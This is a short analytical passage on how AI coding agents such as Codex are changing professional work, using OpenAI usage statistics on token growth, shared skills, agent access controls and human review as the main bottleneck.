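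Comparing OpenAI with other organisations has limits. A law firm's staff may not use Codex because they have a specialised legal agent that does not appear in OpenAI's data. Token counts also measure how much text a model produces rather than how much useful work gets done. The median member of OpenAI's legal staff generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that does not mean they did 13 times as much legal work.

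Still, reorganising work does seem to be getting easier. Codex users can save a workflow as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions that colleagues can share. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in mid-June. If agents cut the 200 hours of setup in the earlier example to 20, the sole practitioner would recover the time after about 52 tasks, which would take roughly six months instead of five years. Small firms would gain most because they have fewer tasks over which to recover the setup time.

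Agents help much less with the other obstacles. They cannot consent on a client's behalf, change what an insurer pays for, or retrieve a blood test from a hospital that does not share its records. Giving them access to existing software also creates new work. An agent that logs in as a lawyer may be able to open every client's files, so the firm has to limit the agent's access and record what it does.

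Checking is likely to become the main bottleneck. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more agents at once, which increases the number of drafts that someone has to review. A professional who completes eight one-hour tasks by hand in an eight-hour day could approve at most 24 pieces of agents' work in the same time if each had to be checked for 20 minutes, or ten if each check took 45 minutes, however many agents were running.
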